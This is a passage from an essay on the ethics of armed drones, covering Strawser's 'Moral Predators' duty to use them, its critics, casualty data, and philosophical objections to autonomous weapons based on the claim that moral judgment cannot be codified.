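# Bradley Strawser's Duty to Use Drones, Its Critics, and the Question of Autonomous Weapons

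## Strawser's 2010 argument for a duty to use drones

An armed drone is an aircraft with nobody aboard. A human operator flies it over a data link, sometimes from another continent, and decides when it fires. According to Ramdasani (2013), an Indian colonel, the United States military has flown armed drones in Afghanistan since 2001 and in Iraq and Yemen since 2002, the CIA in Pakistan since 2004, Britain in Afghanistan since 2007 and Israel in Gaza since 2008. By 2010 strikes had become common. Jang, in the *National Security Law Journal*, cites an estimate that American drones killed 801 militants in Pakistan that year, compared with 195 deaths from 2004 to 2007.

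That same year the American philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser published "Moral Predators: The Duty to Employ Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles" in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He argued that a military that fights justly does wrong if it sends a crewed aircraft where a drone would do as well, because it must not expose its own people to deadly risk unnecessarily. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Jenkins (2014), a philosopher who later wrote with Strawser, calls this by far the best-known argument in favour of drone strikes.

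Strawser served eight years on active duty in the US Air Force, some of them as an anti-terrorism officer, and taught philosophy for a time at the Air Force Academy, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, a profile published while he was finishing his doctorate at the University of Connecticut. He told the interviewer that he had started out "ethically suspicious of drones" and that his own conclusion surprised him. He then took a post at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where he taught ethics to officers and edited *Killing by Remote Control* (2013), a collection of essays on the morality of unmanned weapons.

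Strawser worked within just war theory, the body of moral thought on when people may fight a war and how. According to the philosopher of law David Luban, just war theorists hold that some wars and tactics are permissible and others are not. They judge the decision to go to war separately from the conduct of the fighting. A state needs a just cause to go to war, and the standard one is defence against an invader. Once the fighting has begun, two rules govern each attack. Under the rule of discrimination, soldiers may intentionally attack only legitimate targets, never civilians. Proportionality requires that the unintended harm of an attack not be excessive for the good it achieves. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be permissible if the attackers did not aim at them and the deaths are in proportion to the military gain. In *Keeping Up With the Drones*, published in April 2010,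 Colonel Mary-Kate Leahy (2010) had asked whether drones were making just war theory obsolete. Strawser kept the theory and added a principle about what commanders owe the people they command.

Strawser also limited which weapons his argument covered. Military writers break an engagement into a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. In the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Erich Riesen, a philosopher who later extended Strawser's argument, sorts weapons by the human's place in that loop. A remotely piloted drone has a human in the loop, because a person decides whom to attack even if machines do much of the rest. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, in its automatic mode, has a human on the loop, because it can complete all four steps by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over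 a set area searching for enemy radars, can operate with the human out of the loop, without even a communications link. As The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024) points out, Strawser confined his article to weapons with a human in or on the loop and set aside autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without a further human decision, as something Western states should ban.

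### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser's principle concerns orders. Someone, X, orders someone else, Y, to bring about a goal, and X has a choice of means. The full wording, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reproduces, comes apart into four conditions:

1. The goal is good.
2. The means that X chooses does not violate the demands of justice.
3. The means does not make the world worse.
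4. The means does not expose Y to potentially lethal risk, unless that risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no less risky means could.

The whole principle is qualified by the phrase "other things being equal." It applies only if the goal is good, so an invading army cannot use it to justify flying drones. The conditions about justice and the state of the world also limit how X may protect Y. A commander could keep a patrol very safe by marching hostages in front of it, or by flattening the village before the patrol goes in, but the principle supports neither.

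The argument depends mainly on the condition that the risk be unnecessary. A risk is unnecessary if it does nothing for the goal. Being avoidable is not enough, because a soldier could avoid every risk by staying at home. A medic may have to cross open ground under fire to reach the wounded, and this principle permits an officer to order her across. It forbids the order if an armoured vehicle could get her there just as quickly. Jenkins compares a police department that sends a person to defuse a bomb when it has a robot in the van that could do the job. Hardly anyone would defend that, and Strawser needs little more than this reaction as a starting point for his argument.

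The principle places the obligation on whoever gives the order. If a pilot would rather fly the mission in person, out of pride or a sense of fairness, the principle implies only that her commander should not send her.

### From the principle to the duty

A drone operator at a ground station is far safer than a pilot over the target. If a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, a commander who sends a pilot anyway exposes her to a deadly risk for no purpose. Strawser therefore concludes that, for any just action, a military that can replace crewed aircraft with drones "without a significant loss of capability" has an ethical obligation to do so. Riesen quotes this version of the claim on the Blog of the APA.

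Quotations of Strawser's argument can leave out its condition about capability. Olsthoorn quotes Strawser's summary only up to "we are obligated to employ UAV weapon systems" (UAV stands for uninhabited aerial vehicle) and ends the sentence there. The geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 11*, includes the rest of the sentence, which makes the obligation depend on someone showing that drones do not significantly reduce the warfighter's capability. Without that clause, Strawser appears to recommend drones in all cases.

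Strawser tolerates a small loss of military capability but no loss in the protection of civilians. In passages that Gregory also quotes, he wrote that the just warrior's added protection must not increase the risk to noncombatants, and that the military should not use a drone if it in any way reduces the ability to respect discrimination and proportionality.

Strawser did not think his proposal was very new. He placed drones in "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", a phrase Jenkins quotes, and held that the same principle had justified the spear, the gun and the tank.

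### An invented case

A hypothetical case with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a country is defending itself against an invasion, and an enemy rocket battery is shelling one of its towns. The commander can send a jet with one pilot, or a drone. The jet mission has a 2 per cent chance of killing the pilot, a 90 per cent chance of destroying the battery and an expected toll of one civilian death. The drone has the same chance of destroying the battery and the same expected civilian toll, but puts no pilot at risk. Suppose also that one civilian death is proportionate to the good of destroying the battery.

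Using jets for a hundred such missions would lose two pilots on average and gain nothing, so the duty to send the drone holds. The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Average effect of choosing drones, over 100 missions | Result on Strawser's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 pilots saved | Duty to send the drone |
| Pilot's risk in the jet falls from 2% to 0 | No pilots saved | No duty from this principle |
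| Drone's success rate falls from 90% to 88% | 2 pilots saved, 2 more failed strikes | Duty holds if the loss is not "significant" |
| Drone's success rate falls from 90% to 60% | 2 pilots saved, 30 more failed strikes | Duty lapses |
| Drone's expected civilian deaths rise from 1 to 1.01 | 2 pilots saved, 1 more civilian killed | The commander should not use the drone |
| Drone's expected civilian deaths fall from 1 to 0.5 | 2 pilots saved, 50 fewer civilians killed | Duty holds, and the civilians supply a further reason |
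| Expected civilian deaths rise from 1 to 40 for jet and drone alike | 2 pilots saved, same civilian toll | If 40 deaths are disproportionate, neither may fly |

The fall in civilian deaths to 0.5 is in a sense the best possible case for Strawser, but his principle of unnecessary risk covers only the two pilots. The fifty civilians give the commander a different reason to use the drone, which would be just as strong if the jet's pilot were perfectly safe. That reason is close to what Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the modern classic of the field, calls due care for civilians. Because the principle concerns only the risk to pilots, the duty weakens as that risk falls. Against an enemy with almost no air defences, a jet pilot is already nearly safe, so the principle gives a commander very little reason to prefer the drone. Anyone who wants to defend drones in such a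 war needs a separate argument, based on accuracy or on a drone's ability to stay over a target for a long time.

In the row with the rise to 1.01, Strawser's conditions give a different answer from a simple count of lives. The drone saves two pilots for every extra civilian it kills, so a commander who only wanted the fewest deaths would choose it, but Strawser's wording rules it out. His position is therefore very different from that of the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin, who argued in 2005 that a state should rank the lives of its own soldiers above those of foreign civilians outside its effective control. Gregory, following the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, compares the two views and, though hostile to Strawser, grants that he puts the soldier's safety below that of noncombatants. Gregory also describes a real case of the trade that Strawser prohibits.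 During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO ordered its pilots to stay above 15,000 feet, which kept them out of reach of anti-aircraft fire but made their bombing less accurate.

The two falls in the drone's success rate show that Strawser's conclusion is a little stronger than the premise meant to support it. Read literally, the principle permits any lethal risk that aids the goal "in some way" that safer means cannot. Two extra successes in a hundred missions are such an aid, so at 88 per cent the principle by itself would let the commander send the jets. The conclusion disregards insignificant losses in effectiveness, so it requires her to send the drone. Strawser could repair this by building a threshold into the premise, so that a deadly risk counts as necessary only when it brings a significant gain, and he has good reason to want that anyway. Olsthoorn opens his article with the Kaiten,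 a torpedo that the Japanese navy used in the Second World War with a volunteer pilot inside who had no chance of survival. The navy gave up these men for a rather minimal gain in accuracy, but even a minimal gain means that, on the literal wording, their deaths were not "unnecessary". A principle against wasting soldiers' lives surely ought to rule that out. But somebody would have to set the threshold, and "significant" gives no figure. At 88 per cent the commander accepts one failed strike for each pilot she saves, and at 60 per cent she accepts fifteen. Most people would probably put the line somewhere in between, and would put it elsewhere if each failure meant another night of rockets on the town.

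In the last row, the duty disappears for a different reason. Strawser compares a drone with a crewed aircraft, assuming that the attack is just and that one of them will carry it out. But Olsthoorn notes that states also use drones where crewed aircraft are not an option, as in targeted killings in countries with which they are not at war. The alternative there is often no strike, and compared with no strike, a drone saves no pilots and kills more civilians. Strawser's principle does not yield a duty to carry out such a strike, however safe the operator is.

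### How strong Strawser took the claim to be

Even where a case meets every condition, the duty is not absolute. Strawser wrote that his principle is strong at first view but that weightier reasons can override it. Philosophers call such a reason pro tanto, meaning that it always counts but can be outweighed. He relied on this point when he denied that the principle leads to autonomous weapons. The Other Side of History reports that he also accepted that militaries should not use drones if studies proved that they make it harder to win the "hearts and minds" of people in the places where they operate. This concession could also fall under the capability condition, since winning the population's support is part of what the military is trying to achieve in a counterinsurgency.

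Jenkins restates the argument as numbered premises with a modest conclusion. Deploying a drone *usually* reduces the risk to soldiers and *usually* sacrifices no greater value, so it is *sometimes* obligatory. Strawser's own conclusion covers any just action that meets the capability condition. The two conclusions are compatible, because a rule can hold for every case that meets its conditions even if few cases do. How many do depends on facts about aircraft, air defences and civilian deaths that philosophers cannot settle by reasoning.

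Little of this appeared in the interview that made him known outside philosophy. In early August 2012 the *Guardian* quoted Strawser as saying of drones, "It's all upside. There's no downside." In a longer extract, which Nick Scott gives in the Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy*, Strawser added that all the empirical evidence showed drones to be more accurate and that the burden of argument should move to the other side. Four days later the newspaper printed a reply from Strawser, who complained that it had misrepresented him. He wrote that he was not defending current US drone policy and that his claim about drones was "entirely conditional": militaries should use them only if the mission is just.

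In its commentary *Reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012), the campaign group Drone Wars UK drew attention to the qualifications in the reply, which held that drones "can be" morally preferable "if" they are capable of being more discriminate than less precise weapons that expose their operators to greater risk. These qualifications change the argument slightly. The 2010 article requires only that a drone be no worse for civilians than the aircraft it replaces, whereas the reply requires it to be better, which makes its accuracy part of the case for using it.

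Strawser had already said in the UConn Today profile, before the interview, that the real-world use of armed drones tends not to be ethical, so it would be unfair to read his reply as a retreat in the face of criticism. In the profile, he questioned the CIA's killing of suspects on grounds of national sovereignty and due process. His examples of justified use were Poland resisting Germany in the Second World War and Kuwait resisting Iraq, which are very different from the strikes in Pakistan. The "no downside" remark fits badly with everything else he published on the subject, so it is fairer to judge him by the conditional version of his argument.

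Putting the argument in conditional form may not clear Strawser of responsibility for its influence. Chris Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, accepted that if drones do not reduce civilian casualties, a conclusion that depends on their doing so does not follow. He worried about what happens when such arguments move from the seminar room to the newspapers. A philosopher asserts only that drones are justified *if* they meet some condition, someone with an interest in the matter supplies evidence that they meet it, and by then the rhetoric has already inclined the listener towards the conclusion. Bertram suggested that psychologists test whether hearing such a conditional, with no evidence for the "if", makes people more likely to believe the conclusion. Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa replied beneath the post that it *should* make them more confident, so long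 as they did not already know the conditional and give the "if" some chance of being true. Bertram was not persuaded. If Ichikawa is right, a conditional defence of drones lends some support to drones even when its author endorses no actual strike.

Bertram also reported that Strawser's evidence in 2010 that drones spare civilians was mainly a brochure from an Israeli arms manufacturer. This is a little harsh, since Strawser also cited an analysis of strikes in Pakistan by the political scientist Avery Plaw, as Gregory records. However, Plaw's figures covered 2004 to 2007, the years of the 195 deaths in Jang's comparison, and stopped well before the campaign reached the size it had when Strawser's article appeared.

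## Objections to the duty to use remotely piloted drones

Bertram disputed Strawser's evidence. Other critics argued that drones would be objectionable even if the evidence were good, because killing without risk is unfair or dishonourable, or because it makes going to war too easy. Strawser had answered several of these objections in his 2010 article, and three years later he included work by some of the critics in *Killing by Remote Control*.

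Strawser gathered eleven essays for *Killing by Remote Control*, on the justification of remote killing, the use of drones, and autonomous weapons. His introduction separated two questions that are often confused, whether killing by remote control is wrong in itself and whether the way states actually use drones is wrong. Reviewers mostly liked the book. *Drones in the Crosshairs* (2013), in The Philosophers' Magazine, praised its lack of editorial bias but regretted that no author argued from a Middle Eastern or Asian perspective. Harry van der Linden (2015), a philosopher writing in a sociology annual, complained that only one contributor paid any attention to the people who live under drones. *Drones in Theory and in Practice*, in the Toronto Review of Books, reported that philosophers widely believe no compelling theoretical argument rules out drones altogether, and doubted that the dissenting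 chapters would change that view.

### Fairness

The asymmetry objection is that killing is unfair or unjust when one side runs almost no risk. Traditional just war theory lends this some support. Under its doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just, provided they follow the rules of war. This right is often explained by the threat each soldier poses to the other, but a drone operator in Nevada threatens people who cannot threaten her. The Yale law professor Paul Kahn concluded in 2002 that "riskless warfare" undermines the justification for killing in war, because soldiers may kill only in self-defence while both sides are at risk.

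Strawser's answer in 2010 relied on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who rejects the moral equality of combatants. McMahan holds that a soldier who fights for an unjust cause wrongs the people he attacks and gains no right to kill them when they shoot back. It follows that a soldier fighting for a just cause has no duty to share the risk with him, much as a police officer has no duty to give an armed robber a chance to hit her.

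McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, also argued against Kahn. If only soldiers under threat may kill, then troops may not intervene to stop a massacre abroad, because the killers pose no danger to them before they intervene. The killers could even keep the intervention unlawful by ignoring the troops. Kahn makes an exception when the parties are already fighting each other on roughly equal terms. McMahan points out that this excludes the genocide of a defenceless population, which is surely where intervention is easiest to justify.

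In *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, Jai Galliott (2012) replied that Strawser could not dismiss moral equality so easily. He argued that once the asymmetry reaches a certain level, the justification for going to war may disappear, leaving some sort of policing action as the only option. The exchange continued in the *Journal of Military Ethics* until Galliott's closing piece later that year. Hall, in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, treats that piece as typical of a moderate school of critics, who think drone warfare violates proportionality and want states to regulate, reduce or outlaw it.

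Under Galliott's threshold, if a state can watch and strike its opponents at will while they cannot reach it, they may not be dangerous enough to justify a war. This argument does not assume that a state owes its enemy a fair chance. Strawser could accept it, since his duty covers only just actions. But Galliott is probably not right about every very unequal conflict. A militia that is helpless against drones may still be slaughtering its neighbours, so a large imbalance between two armed forces does not settle whether there is a just cause for war.

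Uwe Steinhoff, the contributor whom van der Linden singled out, does not think drones are wrong in themselves either. His chapter on extreme asymmetry places them in a history of white, imperial powers killing people who could barely fight back. Those people, he wrote, might feel they were being treated "like cockroaches on the receiving side of pest control". He also worried that such a large imbalance seems to justify terrorism by the other side. According to van der Linden's *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016), Steinhoff proposed that the United States give up drones to show its enemies the minimal respect needed for later reconciliation.

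Van der Linden doubts that the lack of risk explains why people find drones repugnant, because a cruise missile launched from a ship is just as one-sided and few people find it as disturbing. Resentment of drones has military consequences whatever its cause. Olsthoorn cites a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers. Strawser had conceded that losing local support could be a reason to stop using drones, so this part of Steinhoff's case is a factual dispute about particular campaigns.

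### Courage and restraint

The philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote in his chapter "War without Virtue?" that there is something inherently dishonourable about killing people one watches on a screen who cannot shoot back. He admitted that this intuition is "remarkably hard to unpack". Strawser had expressed some sympathy for the intuition in 2010, but held that a sentiment is not a moral argument and that militaries may disregard it.

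That reply doesn't address Sparrow's further argument that drone operators, his "desk jockey warriors", mostly lack the traditional martial virtues of courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. He thinks armies need a culture that prizes these virtues because it restrains the young men they send to kill. If that culture decays while most killing is done remotely, it won't be there to restrain infantry the next time a country has to send them. Sparrow is making a prediction about atrocities, and he could be right even if the feeling of dishonour is worthless as an argument. Van der Linden finds this argument weak because it assumes that the habits of drone crews will spread through an army that still trains for ground combat.

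Olsthoorn, who teaches military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy, starts from Walzer's demand that soldiers avoid aiming at civilians and also accept risk to themselves to spare them. Drone crews do not meet this demand. But Walzer assumed that reducing the risk to soldiers increases the risk to civilians, as when NATO pilots flew high over Kosovo. Olsthoorn argues that drones can make both groups safer, because they can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and give their operators a better view. A commander who sent a pilot anyway might endanger both the pilot and civilians just to prove the pilot's courage. Olsthoorn concludes that soldiers are defined by their restraint in using violence, and he ranks justice and temperance above physical courage. He also notes that Walzer's 2009 restatement of his principle omits the requirement to accept risk.

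Sparrow also values restraint, but he and Olsthoorn disagree about whether soldiers will keep it once their work no longer requires courage. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British drone crews and found that the crew of a low-flying jet may be more emotionally disengaged than a drone crew. Some drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress. This evidence refutes the common picture of drone warfare as a video game, but people can be distressed by killing and still carry out strikes they should refuse. Van der Linden lists conditions that might make refusal less likely: operators cannot hear the suffering they cause, and analysts and superiors also take part in each killing, which weakens everyone's sense of responsibility.

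### Civilian deaths

Whether drones meet Strawser's condition about civilians depends on casualty figures, and the figures he took from Avery Plaw stopped in 2007. In 2010, Plaw and two colleagues published a larger database in *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign*, an article in Terrorism Monitor. They compared press reports of 144 strikes up to June 2010 and counted 1,372 dead: 1,098 suspected militants, 68 civilians and 206 people whose status they could not determine.

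In the count by Plaw and his colleagues, civilians make up 5 per cent of the dead, or 20 per cent if all the unknowns were civilians. The unknowns matter because, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter explains on the blog Duck of Minerva, a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian under international humanitarian law. The defence analyst Lawrence Lewis found that both official and independent counts often depart from this rule. Plaw and his colleagues presumed only women and children under 13 to be civilians, so they counted a farmer or a boy of 14 as a militant if the newspapers called him one. Their arithmetic is also careless. They give 16.5 militants for each civilian in the text and 19.2 in a note, but their totals give 16.1.

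In "Counting the Dead", his chapter in the 2013 book, Plaw compared four databases covering 2004 to 2011. Civilian deaths averaged between 3.86 and 23.85 per cent of militant deaths, depending on the database, and the ratio fell in the later years in all four. He judged civilian casualties "moderate to low" and the campaign proportionate. Van der Linden objects that Plaw left out the wounded and the people traumatised by drones circling overhead, and that he assumed Pakistan was a war zone in which the military standard of proportionality applies.

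Estimates of civilian deaths from drone strikes vary widely even for a single year. For 2010, the New America Foundation counted 16 civilian deaths in Pakistan, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 89 to 197. In June 2011 the White House adviser John Brennan said there had not been "a single collateral death" in a year. Lawfare compares his claim with the Bureau's figures. Outside reporters could not enter the tribal areas freely, and much of the information came from officials. The International Crisis Group's *Drones Myths and Reality in Pakistan* warns that these officials had an interest in reporting too many civilian deaths or too few.

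Even a perfect count would not show that Strawser's condition holds, because the condition compares a drone with another means of carrying out the same attack, and these ratios describe only drones. Comparisons with crewed aircraft exist, but they conflict. A reader's comment beneath Carpenter's post quotes a finding by Lewis that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft. In 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf claimed that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed 35 times more civilians than crewed airstrikes did on conventional battlefields. In *The Precision of Drones*, Barela and Plaw (2016) showed that Zenko and Wolf had compared deaths per drone strike with deaths per bomb from crewed aircraft, although a strike often involves several bombs or missiles.

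Barela and Plaw compared civilian deaths per strike in two groups of countries from 2014 to 2016. The rate was 0.067 in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where drones predominated, and 0.099 in Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft did. They did not think this proved drones more precise, because the battlefields were very different and both campaigns mixed the two kinds of aircraft. Their yearly averages for the first three countries, taken from three independent databases, are more informative.

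| Year | Strikes | Minimum civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55 | 94 | 1.70 |
| 2010 | 117 | 42 | 0.36 |
| 2011 | 86 | 57 | 0.66 |
| 2012 | 103 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 2013 | 56 | 23 | 0.40 |
| 2014 | 48 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2015 | 45 | 2 | 0.05 |

Drones may not have caused all of the 2009 deaths, since cruise missiles killed as many as 41 civilians in one attack in Yemen late that year. The fall is still far too large for better aircraft to be a likely explanation. *Double Standards* (2021) attributes the sharp drop in Pakistan to a change of policy. The Obama administration required "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians, and began applying this rule 18 to 30 months before announcing it. Lewis likewise stresses planning and training over the weapon. So the same model of drone might meet Strawser's condition under one set of rules and fail it under another.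 If it failed, Strawser would have to ground it, but Asa Kasher, who still put soldiers first in the 2013 book, would not.

Grégoire Chamayou thinks that defenders of drones compare them with aerial bombing because both involve aircraft, when they should compare them with other ways of killing a particular person. By Chamayou's figures, as Hall reports them, the Hellfire missiles that Predators carry kill within 15 metres and wound within 20, while a grenade kills within 3. The missile's lethal area is therefore 25 times as large. Chamayou thinks armies prefer the missile because somebody has to get close to the target to throw a grenade.

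This is a fair challenge to Strawser. Under his principle, commanders should consider any less risky means, and if a raid on foot would spare civilians, the case for a drone fails, however dangerous the raid is for the soldiers. But blast radius is a poor measure of a raid's risk to civilians, because soldiers have to reach the house and get out again, perhaps shooting all the way, while a drone crew can wait until the target is alone on a road. Even van der Linden, who opposes American force in Pakistan in any form, grants that ground troops there would have killed more civilians than the drones did.

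More recent figures come from Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025, compared with 226 the year before, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). One drone hit a car of volunteers evacuating residents from Kostiantynivka. Short-range drones killed another 418 civilians in the first half of 2026, according to UN figures in Teknisk Ukeblad's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026). That is 30 per cent of the 1,396 civilian deaths from all weapons reported in Global Issues' *UN reports deadly month for Ukrainian civilians as Russian attacks intensify* (2026). In September, they killed or injured 562 civilians, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), which counts long-range drones and missiles together in a separate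 total.

These numbers show that giving an operator a camera does not guarantee that civilians are protected. They do not refute a claim about Predators, because the weapons are different, nobody knows how many civilians artillery would have killed if it had been used instead, and Russian forces, whose invasion fails Strawser's first condition, caused most of the civilian casualties. The numbers also support a warning in McMahan's foreword, which agreed with Strawser that riskless weapons are "unambiguously good in the hands of just combatants" but added that nobody can restrict them to such hands.

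### Making war easier

A weapon that does less harm per strike can still do more harm overall if having it leads a government to strike more often. Suppose a government would order ten strikes if it had only jets, with each strike killing two civilians on average, but forty strikes if it had drones, with each killing one on average. Drones would halve the deaths per strike but double the total from twenty to forty. Total harm rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the harm per strike shrinks.

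Van der Linden argues that because no American soldiers were at risk in Pakistan, the government could run a long drone campaign there in near secrecy, against people who mostly posed little threat to the United States. He reports that by October 2014 investigators had identified only 4 per cent of the dead as members of al-Qaeda. He also points to Libya in 2011, where President Obama announced an intervention without asking Congress, partly because it needed no ground troops.

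Between 2009 and 2010 strikes doubled while civilian deaths fell by more than half, so the table above is not a straightforward case of the effect. But the number of strikes should be compared with how many the United States would have carried out without drones, which might have been close to zero in Pakistan. Additional strikes are also not always bad. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue in the 2013 book that drones could make democracies more willing to stop atrocities abroad, since voters dislike risking their own troops for foreigners. Van der Linden doubts that drones would have been much use in Rwanda. McMahan expects drones both to reduce inhibitions about fighting justified wars and to weaken deterrence of unjust ones.

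Strawser replies that this is an objection to policy, not to the weapon. He seems to be right in the case of a commander planning one justified strike. If she chose a jet over a drone, she would endanger a pilot without stopping some other official from ordering a bad strike later. Without some limit, the objection would also apply to body armour and field hospitals. They too make wars easier to start, but hardly anyone wants governments to withhold them so that voters will feel the losses.

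The answer is much less convincing for a government deciding whether to build a drone fleet. That decision is itself a policy, and its foreseeable effects include the strikes that the government and its successors will be tempted to order. Strawser's own principle forbids means that make the world worse. Olsthoorn calls the separation of what a drone is from how militaries use it "somewhat artificial", since the absence of risk leads states to use drones for questionable operations. A government with strict rules and an attentive legislature might reasonably trust itself with a fleet, but one that expects to strike in secret has a reason not to build one, even though it could in theory behave better.

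### A treaty ban or a legal duty

Van der Linden wants an international treaty banning all armed drones. He expects these weapons to spread to many states and armed groups, and doubts that the new users will choose their targets more carefully than the United States did. He concedes that remote killing may not be wrong in itself, but thinks that "deadly surveillance" is, because a crew watches a man for days, comes to see him as a person rather than a threat, and then kills him. But long observation also allows a crew to recognise a mistake or wait for children to leave, so a rule against it could lead to more civilian deaths.

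In *The New Way of War*, the law professor Oren Gross (2016) asked whether states might have a legal duty to use drones. He found no such duty in any treaty or in customary law, and thought states were very unlikely to agree to one. But he argued that courts and lawyers could derive one by interpreting existing rules, above all the rule that attackers must take all "feasible" precautions to spare civilians. More is feasible for a state that owns precise weapons, so it would have a heavier duty than a state without them. Gross's duty depends on drones being more precise, which the evidence leaves unsettled. But because it rests largely on protecting civilians, it could apply even where a jet pilot would be perfectly safe and Strawser's duty would no longer hold.

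## The 2015 objections to autonomous weapons

Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk seems to support autonomous weapons as well as drones, since a machine that picks its own targets could take a soldier's place in danger. But in a 2010 passage that Riesen quotes on the Blog of the APA, Strawser judged the "principled objections" to autonomous weapons strong enough to override the principle. In 2015 he supported this judgment with two such objections in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons", an article written with Jenkins and the philosopher Duncan Purves and published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*.

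The three authors had in mind weapons more capable than the Phalanx, a naval gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor firing it. The weapon they imagined would make decisions so sophisticated that even its designers might not understand them, but it could make decisions only about fighting and could not play chess or diagnose an illness.

They set two tests for a good objection. It should not depend on faults in present technology, which engineers may correct, and it should preferably not also condemn driverless cars, which most people welcome. The best-known objections do badly on these tests. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons would be unable to tell civilians from fighters, but better sensors and software might solve that problem. Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody could justly be blamed: the programmers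 could not have predicted the attack, the commander did not control it, and a machine cannot suffer punishment. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, doubt that this matters if the machine never makes a mistake. Dombrovszki (2021) points out in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the same gap in responsibility arises when a driverless car kills a pedestrian.

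### Rules and moral judgment

The anti-codifiability thesis is the claim that no complete set of rules can capture moral judgment. The legal scholar John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the argument that the authors built on it:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

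To reach a conclusion about war, the argument also needs the premise that whatever decides whom to kill must be capable of moral judgment. The authors take this premise from just war theory, which assumes that moral agents do the fighting.

They rely mainly on two British philosophers for the claim that moral judgment cannot be codified. John McDowell argued in 1979 that anyone who follows a moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes reach an answer that seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that good moral judgment does not use general principles at all, because it responds to the details of each case.

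Proportionality is a good example of the difficulty. Suppose a programmer limits civilian deaths to two for each rocket battery destroyed. The limit is too strict if the battery is about to hit a crowded hospital, and too generous if it has run out of rockets. She can add both exceptions, but then she needs others for when the hospital is half empty or a lorry with more rockets is an hour away, and on McDowell's view she will never finish the list.

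Philosophers who do believe in general principles mostly accept that applying them takes judgment. The article cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties but left people to judge which matters most in a given situation. The authors did not say whether this judgment requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views of particular cases until they fit together. They were confident that a programmed machine could have none of these, partly because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that a list of instructions can never reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions.

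Danaher finds it plausible, though not certain, that moral judgment can't be codified. He thinks the authors said too little in defence of the premise about machines. A programmer need not write down any moral principles if the machine can infer its own from a large set of examples. She might also copy the workings of a human brain in software without knowing what principles, if any, the brain follows.

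The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise describes the authors' picture of AI as outdated. Its main example is AlphaGo, which learned from data and trial and error to beat the best human players at the board game Go. Nobody wrote its strategy as a list of rules, and the program does not store it as one. The essay also discusses Noah Goodall's proposal for driverless cars, in which people would score recordings of real and simulated crashes as morally better or worse and engineers would train a network on the scores. A military could do the same with recordings of battles. Language models have since learned from examples to discuss moral problems that their developers never thought of, and nobody had to give them a complete moral code.

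The authors could reply that a trained network is still a long list of numbers with a fixed procedure for combining them. If such a network always judged well, its numbers would amount to a code for morality. The premise about machines is true in that broad sense of "codifiable". But McDowell was arguing against codes in a narrower sense, meaning principles that a person could state and then apply. His view is compatible with a network judging well without such principles, as a brain apparently does. The argument is valid only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises, and the authors supported the claim about morality only in the narrow sense.

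None of this shows that a network trained on battles would judge well. It would copy the mistakes of the people who scored its examples, and it might go badly wrong in a situation unlike any of those examples. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argued that it will be hard to program machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. Machines without consciousness would lack capacities such as empathy, while conscious ones might have moral standing, which raises the question of whether people may make them follow orders. This argument is easier to defend than the 2015 one, but a difficulty in programming is much closer to the kind of fault that the 2015 objection was meant not to depend on.

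The authors knew that their claims about minds and morality might be false, but replied that if the claims are true, they are true "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", so no advance in technology could change them. This answers the charge that the objection depends on present technology, but it doesn't make the claims more likely to be true, and a government deciding whether to ban a weapon needs to know how likely they are.

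### Better soldiers without judgment

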